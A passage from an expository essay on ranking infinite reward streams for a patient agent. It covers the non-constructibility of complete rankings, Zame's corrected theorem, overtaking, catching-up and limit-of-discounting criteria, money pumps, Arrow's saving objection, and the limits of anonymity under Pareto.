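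A complete patient ranking would give us such a colouring. For any infinite list of dates, we construct two streams, exactly one of which gets a unit in each period. The first stream gets the unit from the first date on the list, the second stream gets it from the second date, and they keep alternating at each later date on the list. We colour the list red if the agent prefers the second stream, and blue otherwise.

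| Dates on the list | First stream | Second stream |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, ... | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ... | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ... |
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, ... | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ... | 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ... |
| 2, 3, 6, 7, 10, 11, ... | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, ... | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, ... |

Suppose a list is red and we delete its first date, as in the second row. The new first stream is the old second stream, which the agent preferred to the old first stream. The new second stream is the old first stream without its opening run of 1s, so it is no better than the old first stream. The agent therefore prefers the new first stream to the new second, and the shorter list is blue.

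Suppose a list is blue, and suppose we keep only its second, third, sixth, seventh, tenth and eleventh dates and so on, as in the third row. The new first stream has 1s only where the old second stream did, so it is no better than that stream. The new second stream has a 1 wherever the old first stream did, except in the opening run, and has infinitely many extra 1s. If we move a few of these extra 1s into the opening run, the new second stream is never lower than the old first stream and is higher in infinitely many periods. The agent therefore prefers the new second stream to the new first, so the shorter list is red.

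So every infinite list of dates contains lists of both colours, which makes the colouring non-Ramsey. This argument slightly simplifies Lauwers's own.

### Sets without a probability

Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, derives a non-measurable set instead. If we toss a fair coin forever and write 1 for heads and 0 for tails, we get a random stream. Most sets of streams have a definite probability of containing it. For example, the set of streams that begin with 1 has probability 1/2. A non-measurable set is so irregular that it has no such probability.

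Suppose that a complete ranking of these streams satisfies finite anonymity and strong Pareto, and that its comparisons have definite probabilities. We draw two streams at random. Rearranging finitely many coin tosses in either stream cannot affect which one is better, so by a theorem of Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage, the probability that a given stream is better is 0 or 1. This probability is the same for both streams. It cannot be 1 for both, so it must be 0, and the two streams tie with probability 1.

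It follows that some particular stream z ties with almost every stream. If we draw a random stream and reverse its first toss, the result is just as random, so with probability 1 both versions tie with z and hence with each other. But under strong Pareto one of them is better, which is a contradiction. When rewards can take any value from 0 to 1, Zame needs only weak Pareto, because instead of reversing a toss he can raise every reward by amounts that shrink quickly.

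In *Social welfare relations and irregular sets* (2020, journal version 2023), Dubey and Laguzzi derive a set without the Baire property. A set of streams has this property if, for all but a negligible collection of streams, finitely many rewards determine whether a stream belongs to the set. "Negligible" is meant topologically, not probabilistically. A collection is negligible if it can be covered by a sequence of sets such that, for each set, any finite opening can be extended to a longer one that no stream in that set begins with.

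They also prove that the existence of such irregular sets does not imply that a complete patient ranking exists. Some models of set theory contain non-measurable, non-Ramsey and non-Baire sets, but no complete ranking that satisfies finite anonymity and intermediate Pareto.

### What dependent choice still allows

Mathematicians often work with a weaker principle called dependent choice, which allows an endless sequence of choices in which each may depend on the one before. Zame explains that this is enough to prove, for instance, that every bounded sequence of real numbers has a convergent subsequence, and that almost all of formal economics needs nothing stronger. Relying on it alone also doesn't affect incomplete rules such as the Suppes–Sen principle, because their definitions involve no choices.

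The usual axioms of set theory with dependent choice cannot prove that a complete patient ranking exists. In 1970, Robert Solovay constructed a model of these axioms in which every set of real numbers is measurable. Adrian Mathias showed in 1977 that this model also has no non-Ramsey sets. It therefore contains no complete ranking that satisfies finite anonymity and weak Pareto.

Solovay's construction assumes that the existence of an inaccessible cardinal, a very large infinite number, is consistent with the other axioms. In *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams*, Greinecker and Nielsen (2025) point out that a model without non-Baire sets does not require this assumption, because Saharon Shelah constructed one in 1984 from the ordinary axioms alone. Dubey and Laguzzi's result therefore supports the need for choice without relying on an inaccessible cardinal.

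Zame also proves that, even with the full axiom of choice, no formula of set theory can be proved from the standard axioms to define a complete ranking with finite anonymity and weak Pareto. Some formula may still define one, even though those axioms are not enough to prove that it does. If every set is constructible in Kurt Gödel's sense, such a formula exists, but the standard axioms do not settle whether every set is constructible.

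### The correction to Zame's first theorem

Zame claims in his Theorem 1 that any strict preference that treats all periods equally leaves almost all pairs of streams unranked or tied. If this were true, even Svensson's complete rankings would leave almost all pairs tied.

Greinecker and Nielsen found a counterexample by making a small change to Svensson's proof. Svensson's method of extending the partial order may create new ties between groups of streams. Greinecker and Nielsen use a version of Szpilrajn's lemma that adds no ties, so two streams tie only if one is a finite rearrangement of the other. A stream has only countably many finite rearrangements, and the probability that a second random stream is one of them is zero. The agent therefore strictly ranks almost every pair.

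The mistake concerns inner measure, which is the highest probability of any measurable set that fits inside a given set. Let L be the set of pairs of streams in which the first is better, and R the set in which the second is better. Zame correctly shows that L and R both have inner measure zero, and then concludes that their union does too. But two non-measurable sets can together form a measurable set with positive probability. Greinecker and Nielsen show that in the counterexample, L and R together have probability 1, although neither contains a measurable set with positive probability.

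Zame's step is valid when L and R are measurable. His Theorems 2, 3 and 4 concern non-measurability, the insufficiency of dependent choice and the lack of a provable definition. Their proofs assume that L and R are measurable and derive a contradiction, so the theorems still hold, as do their counterparts for streams of 0s and 1s. *Theoretical Economics*, which published Zame's paper, has accepted the correction.

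Theorem 1 also holds for measurable patient rankings, which include the familiar explicit rules. If we compare two sequences of fair coin tosses by their running totals, the lead keeps switching forever. Their long-run averages are both 1/2, so comparing them by averages gives a tie.

This is a less serious problem than it sounds, because both streams come from the same coin and we have little reason to expect one to be better. If the first stream's coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time and the second's 50 per cent, then with probability 1 the first stream's total eventually stays above the second's, and both rules rank the first stream higher.

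### Is an indescribable preference of any use?

In his survey, Lauwers argues that the debate about how to evaluate the distant future should include only criteria we can construct. He concludes that Svensson's proof "contributes almost nothing" to the question of how exactly to order infinite streams. Dubey and colleagues similarly hold that policy makers cannot use Svensson's ranking. Hermann Weyl compared a non-constructive proof to being told that a treasure exists but not where it is.

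The objection is even stronger for a single agent. If an agent chooses between two streams by running a finite program on their rewards, the program itself describes the agent's preferences. By the Lauwers–Zame theorem, no such program can completely rank all streams while satisfying finite anonymity and intermediate Pareto.

Svensson's theorem still shows that a patient agent's axioms are consistent. An opponent of patience must therefore appeal to some further requirement, such as continuity or a real-valued utility, or argue that a rational agent must be able to state its preferences. One objection to the last argument is that an agent unable to state a complete ranking can still state an incomplete one.

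Equal treatment of periods makes the ranking indescribable. Complete rankings with strong Pareto are easy to describe if the agent may favour earlier periods, and they can also satisfy other kinds of fairness. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders satisfying consequentialist equity*, give an explicit example for rewards such as 0, 1, 2 and so on. Their rule favours reducing the gap between a badly off period and a well off one, but it uses dates to break ties, so it prefers (2, 1, 0, 0, ...) to (1, 2, 0, 0, ...).

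### Streams that eventually repeat

An agent may never have to compare all possible streams. If it follows a fixed rule in a deterministic environment with finitely many states, it eventually returns to an earlier state, and from then on its rewards repeat in a cycle. For such eventually periodic streams, there is an explicit ranking that is complete and patient.

The agent prefers the stream with the higher average reward over its repeating cycle. If these averages are equal, the gap between the two streams' running totals eventually repeats too. The agent then prefers the stream whose running total is higher on average over one cycle of that gap.

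| Streams compared | Lead of the first in running total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 0, ...) | 1, 0, 0, 0, ... | Tie |
| (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) | 1, 0, 1, 0, ... | First is better, by 1/2 |
| (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, ...) and (0, 2, 0, 2, 0, ...) | 1, −1, 1, −1, ... | Tie |

Finite anonymity holds because a finitely rearranged stream's lead over the original eventually returns to zero. Strong Pareto holds because an improvement in any period raises either the average reward or the eventual lead. The ranking is also stationary, since delaying both streams only delays the lead. If the only rewards are 0 and 1, a real-valued function can represent the ranking, because there are only countably many eventually periodic streams of 0s and 1s.

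*The limit of discounted utilitarianism* (Jonsson and Voorneveld, 2018) proposes a rule for streams in general that agrees with this one. It compares the streams' discounted sums as the discount factor δ approaches 1. The difference between the sums for a and b is 1/(1 + δ), which approaches 1/2. For eventually periodic streams, the difference always approaches a finite or infinite limit, so the rule ranks every pair of them.

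In *A simple and general axiomatization of average utility maximization for infinite streams*, Li and Wakker give axioms for an agent that ranks streams only by long-run average utility. The agent's options need only include all periodic streams. Ranking by average utility is also complete on eventually periodic streams, but it violates strong Pareto.

In a Markov decision process, an agent repeatedly chooses among finitely many actions, and the result of each action depends on the current state and on chance. If there are finitely many states and the agent's action depends only on the current state, the limit of discounted sums can compare any two streams of expected rewards, because the discounted sums are ratios of polynomials in δ. *Big Advance in Infinite Ethics*, a forum post, reports a proof by Adam Jonsson that the limit can compare any two streams that arise in a Markov decision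 process, but this cannot be true for every possible plan. An agent that can choose a reward of 0 or 1 in each period can produce any stream of 0s and 1s, so the Lauwers–Zame theorem applies.

Some simple plans fall outside this class. Suppose exactly one of two streams has a reward of 1 at each date, and the other has 0. The first stream has the reward at date 1, and the reward switches streams at dates 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The first stream's cumulative lead at the end of each run is 1, −1, 3, −5, 11 and so on, with ever larger swings. Neither running totals nor the limit of discounted sums can rank this pair. A short computer program can print either stream, but it needs a counter that grows without bound.

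An agent that considers only streams a program can print can still have a complete ranking that satisfies finite anonymity and strong Pareto. We can list all programs and apply Szpilrajn's procedure to one pair of streams at a time. Whenever a pair is still unranked, we rank the stream whose program is listed first above the other. This defines a ranking without the axiom of choice, although no computer could work out how it ranks every pair. But the agent's preference between the two streams with the doubling dates may then depend only on the order of the list.

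## What can a patient agent still compare if it gives up completeness?

An agent can leave such pairs unranked instead of settling them by the order of a list. Asheim (2010), in *Intergenerational Equity*, describes the choice as a dilemma between accepting incompleteness and compromising either equal treatment or sensitivity to every period. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024) lists a family of rankings from economists who accepted incompleteness. These rankings differ mainly in how many pairs they compare.

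### From swaps to sums

The Suppes–Sen principle ranks one stream at least as high as another if the first can be rearranged, by moving finitely many of its rewards, so that it is at least as high as the second in every period. A ranking satisfies finite anonymity and strong Pareto exactly when it agrees with this principle on every pair the principle can compare, so the principle compares the fewest pairs of any such ranking. All patient agents who accept strong Pareto therefore share these comparisons, though they may disagree about every other pair.

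Lauwers shows how little the principle settles with three streams that all end at 0.5 for ever.

| Stream | Opening rewards | Total shortfall from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 3,001 periods at 0.3 | 600.2 |
| y | 2,000 periods at 0.2 | 600 |
| z | 1,000 periods at 0.1, then 1,000 at 0.3 | 600 |

The Suppes–Sen principle cannot compare any two of them. For example, x never falls as low as y, but y reaches 0.5 much earlier, and no rearrangement of the rewards removes either advantage.

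Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proposed a stronger rule in 2007. They count x as at least as good as y if, for some date T,

x1 + ... + xT ≥ y1 + ... + yT, and x_t ≥ y_t for every t > T

The agent ranks one stream at least as high as another if, for some period T, its rewards up to T add up to at least as much and its reward is never lower afterwards. In the example, all three streams are identical after period 3,001, so the agent only has to compare their totals up to then, which are 900.3 for x and 900.5 for both y and z. So y and z tie, and both are better than x. If x had 3,000 periods at 0.3 instead of 3,001, it would tie with the other two.

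Basu and Mitra obtained this rule by adding one axiom to finite anonymity and strong Pareto. Under the new axiom, if two streams are identical after some date, adding the same stream to both must not change their order. By finite anonymity, (2, 0, 0, ...) ties with (0, 2, 0, ...). Adding (1, 0, 0, ...) to both preserves the tie, so (3, 0, 0, ...) ties with (1, 2, 0, ...). The agent is indifferent to moving two units from period 1 to period 2. The same argument works for any amount and any two periods, so streams with the same tail and the same total before it must tie. If the totals differ, strong Pareto ranks the stream with the larger total higher. A ranking satisfies all three axioms exactly when it agrees with the Basu–Mitra rule wherever that rule applies.

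Under the new axiom, a unit of reward matters equally whether a period is good or bad. An agent can reject this and still treat all periods alike. Suppose it instead accepts Hammond equity, under which a stream does not get worse when the rewards of a better period and a worse one move closer together, even if the better period loses far more than the worse one gains. This leads to the leximin rule. The agent compares the lowest rewards of the two openings, then the second lowest if those are equal, and so on. The agent ranks x above y and y above z.

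A weaker axiom covers only transfers in which nothing is lost. An agent that accepts it ranks y above z, because moving 0.1 from each period of z with a reward of 0.3 to one with a reward of 0.1 produces y. But the agent cannot compare either stream with x, so patience does not commit an agent to adding up rewards.

### Comparing running totals

The Basu–Mitra rule applies only if one stream is never lower after some date. This excludes some easy cases, such as

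u = (0.2, 0, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0, ...) and v = (0, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0, 0.1, ...)

Stream u is higher in every odd period and v in every even one, so neither is ahead in every period. But u's running total always exceeds v's by at least 0.1, because the gap alternates between 0.2 and 0.1.

The rule also fails for the earlier streams from a 60 per cent coin and a fair coin, because with probability 1 the fair coin's stream is higher in infinitely many periods. To choose between uncertain futures, an agent needs a rule that can compare such streams.

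Atsumi and von Weizsäcker, in separate papers on economic growth in 1965, and Gale, in another in 1967, compared running totals instead. Let L(T) be x's lead over y after T periods:

L(T) = (x1 − y1) + (x2 − y2) + ... + (xT − yT)

Their work led to three closely related rules.

- **Overtaking.** x is better than y if L(T) is positive at every date after some point. The streams tie if L(T) is zero at every date after some point.
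- **Catching-up.** x is at least as good as y if L(T) is never negative after some point. It is strictly better if L(T) is also positive at infinitely many dates.
- **Gale's formula.** x is at least as good as y if lim inf L(T) ≥ 0 as T grows. L(T) may keep falling below zero, provided the amounts by which it does so shrink to nothing.

Economists do not use these names consistently. Crespo and colleagues define overtaking and catching-up as above, while *The limit of discounted utilitarianism* uses "overtaking" for the second rule and "catching-up" for the third.

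All three rules rank u above v. Overtaking and catching-up differ on a = (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and b = (0, 1, 0, 1, ...), where a's cumulative lead is 1, 0, 1, 0, .... Overtaking leaves the pair unranked because the lead keeps returning to zero, but catching-up ranks a higher. Stationarity and strong Pareto allow only these two results. Some economists consider it impatient to prefer a, and would require indifference to certain rearrangements of infinitely many periods.

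Gale's formula differs from the other two criteria when comparing (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ...) with the same stream delayed by a 0 in front. Both streams add up to 1. Overtaking and catching-up rank the undelayed stream higher because its running total is always ahead, by 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and so on. Gale's formula ranks the streams equally because this lead shrinks to zero.

None of these rules can compare

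p = (1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, ...) and q = (0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, ...)

The lead of p over q repeats the cycle 1, 0, −1, 0 forever. Each stream is strictly ahead at infinitely many dates, so neither overtakes or catches up with the other.

### From finite comparisons to infinite ones

The axioms behind the Basu–Mitra rule do not imply the verdict on u and v. To reach it, an agent needs an axiom connecting its preferences over infinite streams with its preferences over long finite ones. Brock (1970), in *An Axiomatic Basis for the Ramsey-Weizsacker Overtaking Criterion*, required decisions about infinite plans to be consistent with decisions about sufficiently long finite plans.

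In *Resolving distributional conflicts between generations*, Asheim and Tungodden (2004) developed this idea into two axioms and used them to characterise overtaking and catching-up. Suppose we keep x's first n rewards and replace all later ones with y's. The resulting stream has the same tail as y, so an agent that accepts the Basu–Mitra axioms prefers it to y exactly when L(n) is positive. Under the weaker axiom, which gives overtaking, x is better than y if this stream is better than y for every large n. The stronger axiom, which gives catching-up, requires only that the stream be at least as good as y for every large n and better for infinitely many n.

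These axioms concern a different kind of continuity from Diamond's, and they don't require a small gain in every period to count as a small change. They do exclude an agent that values something only the infinite whole has, such as endlessness itself. They also depend on the order of the periods. Order would be an odd basis for comparing people scattered through space, but the periods of one agent's life come in an order.

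### Letting the discount rate vanish

The limit-of-discounting criterion of Jonsson and Voorneveld compares more pairs than any of the rules so far. It counts x as at least as good as y if

lim inf Σ δ^(t−1) (x_t − y_t) ≥ 0 as δ approaches 1 from below

The agent uses discounting only to assign a value to the difference between the streams, and then lets the discounting disappear.

Jonsson and Voorneveld justify this rule by asking how much an agent should receive for having a stream delayed by one period. Suppose a reward of c in the new first period exactly compensates for delaying the stream (1, 0, 1, 0, ...). By stationarity, another c compensates for another delay, so (c, c, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) ties with (1, 0, 1, 0, ...). These streams differ only in the first two periods, where one gives 2c in total and the other gives 1. If the agent adds up finite differences, c must be 1/2, the stream's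 average reward.

The compensation principle generalises this result. Whenever a stream has a long-run average, that average exactly compensates for a delay. This commits the agent to more than the argument from the example does. The argument shows that no other amount c could work, but not that some amount must, since an incomplete ranking may leave the delayed stream unranked against the original for many values of c. Catching-up leaves it unranked for every c strictly between 0 and 1.

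With this principle, the agent can rank p and q. Let s = (1, 0, −1, 0, ...) be the stream of leads. The difference between p and q in each period is the change in the lead, so p − q = s − (0, s). If adding the same stream to two streams never changes their ranking, comparing p with q is the same as comparing s with (0, s). By the compensation principle, s ties with the stream formed by putting the average of s in front of s. That average is 0, so s ties with (0, s), and p ties with q.

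For a and b, the average lead is 1/2, so by the same argument a is better. Jonsson and Voorneveld prove that the compensation principle, strong Pareto and this additivity axiom are enough to rank any two streams whose differences have a convergent sum or eventually repeat.

| Streams compared | Suppes–Sen | Basu–Mitra | Overtaking | Catching-up | Limit of discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 1, 0, 0, ...) and (1, 0, 0, 0, ...) | First | First | First | First | First |
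| y and x | Unranked | y | y | y | y |
| u and v | Unranked | Unranked | u | u | u |
| a and b | Unranked | Unranked | Unranked | a | a |
| p and q | Unranked | Unranked | Unranked | Unranked | Tie |

Taking the limit as δ approaches 1 can rank streams differently from a very low discount rate. The discounted difference between p and q is (1 − δ)/(1 + δ²), which is positive for every δ below 1 but goes to zero in the limit. Every agent that discounts by a constant factor therefore slightly prefers p, even though p and q tie in the limit.

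Taking the limit never reverses a preference of the catching-up rule, but it can turn one into a tie. For example, catching-up ranks a stream with a 1 in periods 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and a 0 in all other periods, above the same stream delayed by one period, because its total reward is ahead by 1 in those periods and level in all others. Those periods become so rare that the long-run average lead is zero, so the limit criterion ranks the two streams equally. It is hard to say whether a patient agent should value a lead that returns forever or disregard the delay because the reward per period is negligible in the long run.

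Some pairs of streams remain unranked even though neither stream's running total ever gets far ahead of the other's. Suppose a stream has a 0 in periods 24 to 47, 120 to 239, 720 to 1,439 and so on, with each run starting at a factorial, and a 1 in all other late periods. Its running average never converges. As δ approaches 1, the compensation required for delaying this stream by one period keeps moving between 3/4 and 1. If the agent is offered 0.9 for the delay, the limit criterion cannot rank the original stream against the one that starts with 0.9 and then repeats the original.

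### How serious is the incompleteness?

*Sustainable Development* (2013) calls overtaking and Ramsey's criterion "seriously incomplete" because they fail to rank many reasonable paths. *Problems and Solutions in Infinite Ethics*, a forum post, cites Zame for the claim that the set of pairs the utilitarian ranking can compare has measure zero. This holds for streams generated by the same fair coin, but, as we saw, an agent has little reason to expect a preference between such streams.

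The objection in *Sustainable Development* is harder to dismiss, because regular cycles like p and q could easily occur in practice. But the limit criterion ranks all such pairs. The streams it leaves unranked mostly alternate between better and worse rewards over longer and longer stretches of time. An agent may encounter some of these, but it is no longer obvious that the agent should be able to rank them.

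Lauwers regards incompleteness as the result of an unbiased position. On this view, someone who requires equal treatment and sensitivity should start with the comparisons these principles support and leave other options unranked until there is a reason to rank them. This is a good reply to the complaint that gaps in the ranking are inconvenient, but it does not yet answer the charge that they are irrational.

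### Must a rational agent be able to compare everything?

In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), the game theorist Robert Aumann called completeness perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory, and found it hard to accept even as a standard for ideal agents. Some choices, such as those between infinite reward streams, are so complex or remote that a reasonable person might decline to form a preference.

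Aumann also showed that, under suitable assumptions about lotteries, an agent with incomplete preferences can still have a utility function that gives preferred options higher numbers, although a higher number does not always indicate a preference. A patient agent that gives up completeness and compares running totals can state its preferences explicitly, but it cannot have even this kind of utility function. Crespo and colleagues proved that no real-valued function gives x a higher value than y whenever x overtakes y, even if the only rewards are 0 and 1.

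The main argument for completeness is that an agent with gaps in its preferences can accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off, which philosophers call a money pump. Suppose an agent uses the catching-up rule and holds p+, which is p with its first reward raised from 1 to 1.5. The lead of p+ over q is 1.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, repeated, so the agent cannot compare them. If someone offers q in exchange for p+, accepting violates none of the agent's preferences. The same is true if that person then offers p in exchange for q. After both trades the agent holds p, which is worse than p+. The trader can continue with slightly worse versions of both streams, and the total loss has no limit.

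This pump would not work on an agent that was indifferent between p and q, because the agent would prefer p+ to q by transitivity and refuse the first trade. Under the limit criterion p and q are tied, so the pump fails against it, but a similar one can use the pairs that the criterion leaves unranked.

One reply is that the agent is allowed to make these trades but does not have to. A gap in its preferences gives it no reason to accept an exchange, so it could keep what it has. A defender of completeness can answer that something is already wrong if an agent can reach a worse outcome without acting against its preferences.

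The agent can answer this objection by remembering which streams it has given up and refusing any stream worse than one it could have kept. After exchanging p+ for q, it refuses p because p is worse than p+, so it keeps q, which is not worse than p+. This policy only limits choices between unranked streams, so it never requires the agent to choose a stream over one it prefers.

A drawback of the policy is that two agents with the same preferences and options may have to act differently because of their pasts. For example, an agent that holds q may accept p if it never owned p+. Although some philosophers think a rational choice should depend only on what can still happen, someone who has adopted a plan often has a reason to carry it out that others lack. It seems no worse for an agent to let an earlier choice settle a matter that its preferences left open.

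An agent that keeps to such choices effectively fills in its ranking one pair at a time. We saw that this never creates a cycle if the agent respects the comparisons it has already made. Finitely many decisions don't require the axiom of choice, so the agent can always complete as much of its ranking as it has needed so far. The money pump therefore gives the agent good reason not to treat every gap as permission to make any trade, but little reason to have a complete ranking in advance, especially since the Lauwers–Zame theorem implies that no patient agent could state one.

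### Arrow's objection

Even where undiscounted rules do compare streams, their verdicts may seem unacceptable. Kenneth Arrow, in a paper from 1999 that Lauwers discusses, imagined an investment by the first generation that benefits all later ones for ever. Suppose each generation would have a reward of 100, but the first can give up everything to raise all later rewards by 0.001. The two streams are

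(100, 100, 100, ...) and (0, 100.001, 100.001, ...)

The second stream's running total is 100 units lower than the first's after the first period, but it gains 0.001 on the first's in each later period. The totals are equal after period 100,001 and the second is higher from then on, so the Basu–Mitra rule and all the rules that extend it rank the second stream higher. A larger initial loss or a smaller gain per period would delay the date when the totals are equal but wouldn't change the ranking.

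Arrow thought that equal treatment was reasonable in itself but conflicted with a strong intuition that morality cannot demand "excessively high saving rates of any one generation, or even every generation". Demanding such saving from every generation raises a further problem. Suppose each period normally gives a reward of 1, and giving up a period's whole reward raises all later rewards by 0.01. After n sacrifices, each later reward is 1 + 0.01n. One more sacrifice loses that amount once and adds 0.01 to every later reward, so the gains make up for the loss after 100 + n periods. Judged by undiscounted sums, any plan with finitely many sacrifices can therefore be improved by adding another. But a plan that sacrifices the reward in every period gives nothing in any period, which is the worst possible result.

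Discounting ensures that the sacrifices stop, but they may go on for a long time. With a discount factor of 0.995 and the same investment, the best plan gives up everything for 99 periods. Anyone who finds it wrong to demand so much from one generation needs a principle about fair burdens, and a low discount rate is a poor substitute for one.

Lauwers adds that Arrow's argument assumes rewards never fall over time. If growth is followed by decline, discounting favours a rich present over a poor future, instead of protecting a poor present from a rich future. What Koopmans called a pity rather than a sin may then become a serious injustice.

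Diminishing returns also soften the objection in practice. A planner without time preference still discounts goods that go to richer generations, so may call for much less saving than a calculation based on goods would imply. The problem remains in principle because the rewards in Arrow's example are already utilities, and any finite loss of utility still counts for less than an endless gain, however small.

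The demand for sacrifice comes from adding up rewards, which patience alone does not require. An agent that applies leximin to the first T periods rejects the sacrifice for every T, because the stream with the sacrifice has the lower minimum, 0 instead of 100. This agent also satisfies finite anonymity and strong Pareto, so equal treatment alone does not have the consequence Arrow feared. But leximin rejects too many sacrifices. It would not lower the first reward from 100 to 99.99 even to double every later one. An agent that relies only on the axiom about lossless transfers can avoid both extremes by leaving Arrow's two streams unranked, which incompleteness allows.

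For a single agent, the objection loses much of its moral force, because the one who makes the sacrifice also receives the benefits. If the agent counts all its periods equally, it should distrust any doubt it feels that giving up 100 today is worth 0.001 in every later period, since people are bad at imagining how small amounts accumulate over 100,000 periods. The repeated investment is a more serious problem. No stopping date is best, and the agent ends up with nothing if it keeps choosing the better of stopping now and stopping one period later. It has to commit to a date that is good enough, knowing that a later one would have been better.

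## How far can equal treatment be extended before it contradicts Pareto?

An agent can satisfy finite anonymity and still prefer a = (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) to b = (0, 1, 0, 1, ...), for example by following the catching-up rule. Lauwers considers this preference a form of impatience. An agent who agrees needs a stronger axiom that also covers rearrangements of infinitely many rewards, and economists have studied two such axioms in particular.

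| Grade of anonymity | Rearrangements that leave a stream equally good | Compatible with strong Pareto? |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | Any rearrangement of finitely many rewards | Yes |
| Fixed-step | Any rearrangement within successive blocks of equal length, such as periods 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and so on | Yes, but not if the ranking is also stationary |
| Strong | Any rearrangement at all | No |

The blocks in a fixed-step rearrangement can be any length, as long as they are all the same length. With blocks of two, swapping the rewards in each block of a gives b, so a and b are equally good under fixed-step anonymity.

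### Why strong anonymity fails

Strong anonymity contradicts strong Pareto for the stream (0, 1, 0, 1, ...). Suppose we move the reward in period 2 to period 1, the reward in every later even period two periods earlier, and the reward in every odd period two periods later. Each period still has exactly one reward. The result is (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...), which is higher than the original in period 1 and equal in every other period. The new stream is better by strong Pareto but equally good by strong anonymity.

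A finite rearrangement could not do this, because adding a 1 to one period would leave some other period without one. Here the 1 in each even period moves to an earlier period and is replaced by a 1 from a later period.

Weak Pareto also conflicts with strong anonymity. Fleurbaey and Michel showed this by applying the same rearrangement to a stream whose rewards fall towards 0 in odd periods and rise towards 2 in even periods.

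| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original stream | 1 | 3/2 | 1/3 | 7/4 | 1/5 | 11/6 |
| Rearranged stream | 3/2 | 7/4 | 1 | 11/6 | 1/3 | 15/8 |

The rearranged stream contains the same rewards but is higher in every period. The example requires a set of rewards ordered like the integers. Dubey and Laguzzi's counting rule excludes such sets, so the example does not affect it.

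When the only rewards are 0 and 1, strong anonymity can require the agent to ignore how often each occurs. Suppose one stream repeats ninety-nine 1s followed by a 0, and another repeats a single 1 followed by ninety-nine 0s. Both contain infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s, so one is a rearrangement of the other. The agent must therefore be indifferent between them, although the first is higher in 98 of every 100 periods and never lower. As Van Liedekerke and Lauwers showed in 1997, strong anonymity therefore conflicts even with intermediate Pareto, which only requires the agent to value improvements in infinitely many periods.

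An agent might permit only rearrangements that preserve long-run proportions. This would avoid the conflict with Pareto for the streams of 0s and 1s, but not in Fleurbaey and Michel's example, where half of the periods have rewards near 0 and half have rewards near 2 both before and after the rearrangement.

### The exact boundary

*On the Existence of Paretian Social Welfare Quasi-Orderings for Infinite Utility Streams* (Mitra and Basu, 2007) was the first to identify exactly where anonymity begins to conflict with strong Pareto. The answer depends on whether a rearrangement is cyclic, meaning that repeating it eventually returns every reward to the period where it started. Swapping periods 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on is cyclic, because every reward is back after two rounds. The rearrangement in the previous examples is not cyclic, because a reward that starts in period 6 moves to periods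 4, 2, 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and never returns.

Mitra and Basu considered the rearrangements that leave every stream equally good under a given ranking, which need not be complete. If the ranking satisfies strong Pareto, these rearrangements are all cyclic and form a group, meaning that undoing one or carrying out two in succession gives another rearrangement in the collection. Conversely, for every group of cyclic rearrangements, there is a ranking that satisfies strong Pareto and under which exactly those rearrangements leave every stream equally good. This ranking works like the Suppes–Sen principle, but uses the rearrangements in the group instead of the finite ones.

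A cyclic rearrangement cannot conflict with strong Pareto because it moves rewards only within separate finite sets of periods. The total in each set stays the same, so no period can gain unless another loses.

If a rearrangement is not cyclic, some rewards move along a chain of periods that is endless in both directions. Lauwers (2009) shows in *Ordering infinite utility streams: maximal anonymity* that treating the original and rearranged streams as equally good then contradicts Pareto, even if every reward is 0 or 1. One example is a stream with a 1 in every period of the chain up to some point and a 0 in every other period. The rearrangement moves all the 1s one step along the chain, so one more period gets a 1 and none loses it.

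The group condition follows from transitivity: if one stream ties with a second, and the second ties with a third, then the first ties with the third. The condition is restrictive because two cyclic rearrangements can combine into one that is not cyclic. *Intergenerational equity and stationarity* (Demichelis, Mitra and Sorger, 2010) gives an example with two sets of swaps.

| Step | Stream |
|---|---|
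| Start | (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) |
| Swap periods 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6, ... | (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...) |
| Then swap periods 2 and 3, 4 and 5, 6 and 7, ... | (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) |

A patient agent can be indifferent to either set of swaps, but strong Pareto rules out indifference to both, even though swapping 2 with 3 seems no more objectionable than swapping 1 with 2. Strong Pareto therefore allows no single strongest form of equal treatment.

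The agent could accept every cyclic rearrangement if it gave up the transitivity of indifference. It would then be indifferent at each step in the table but prefer the last stream to the first. This would serve the agent badly, because someone could lead it from the last stream back to the first through two exchanges to which it is indifferent, and it would lose a unit for nothing.

Fixed-step rearrangements form a group. For example, if one rearrangement stays within blocks of 2 periods and another within blocks of 3, both stay within blocks of 6, and so does their combination. Demichelis and colleagues construct larger groups, including one that also permits rearrangements within growing blocks that end at periods 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on.

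With finitely many periods and rewards of only 0 and 1, anonymity and Pareto together rank every pair of streams by their number of 1s. Lauwers looked for an anonymity axiom that, together with Pareto, would rank every pair of infinite streams by allowing free rearrangement within certain finite sets of periods. He proved that any such axiom involves an ultrafilter, so nobody can describe it explicitly.

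### Fixed-step anonymity and stationarity

Fixed-step anonymity lets an agent compare more streams. The agent can check running totals only at multiples of some number k, rather than at every late date. The catching-up rule cannot rank the streams p = (1, 0, 0, 1, ...) and q = (0, 1, 1, 0, ...), but their totals are equal at every even date, so they tie when k = 2.

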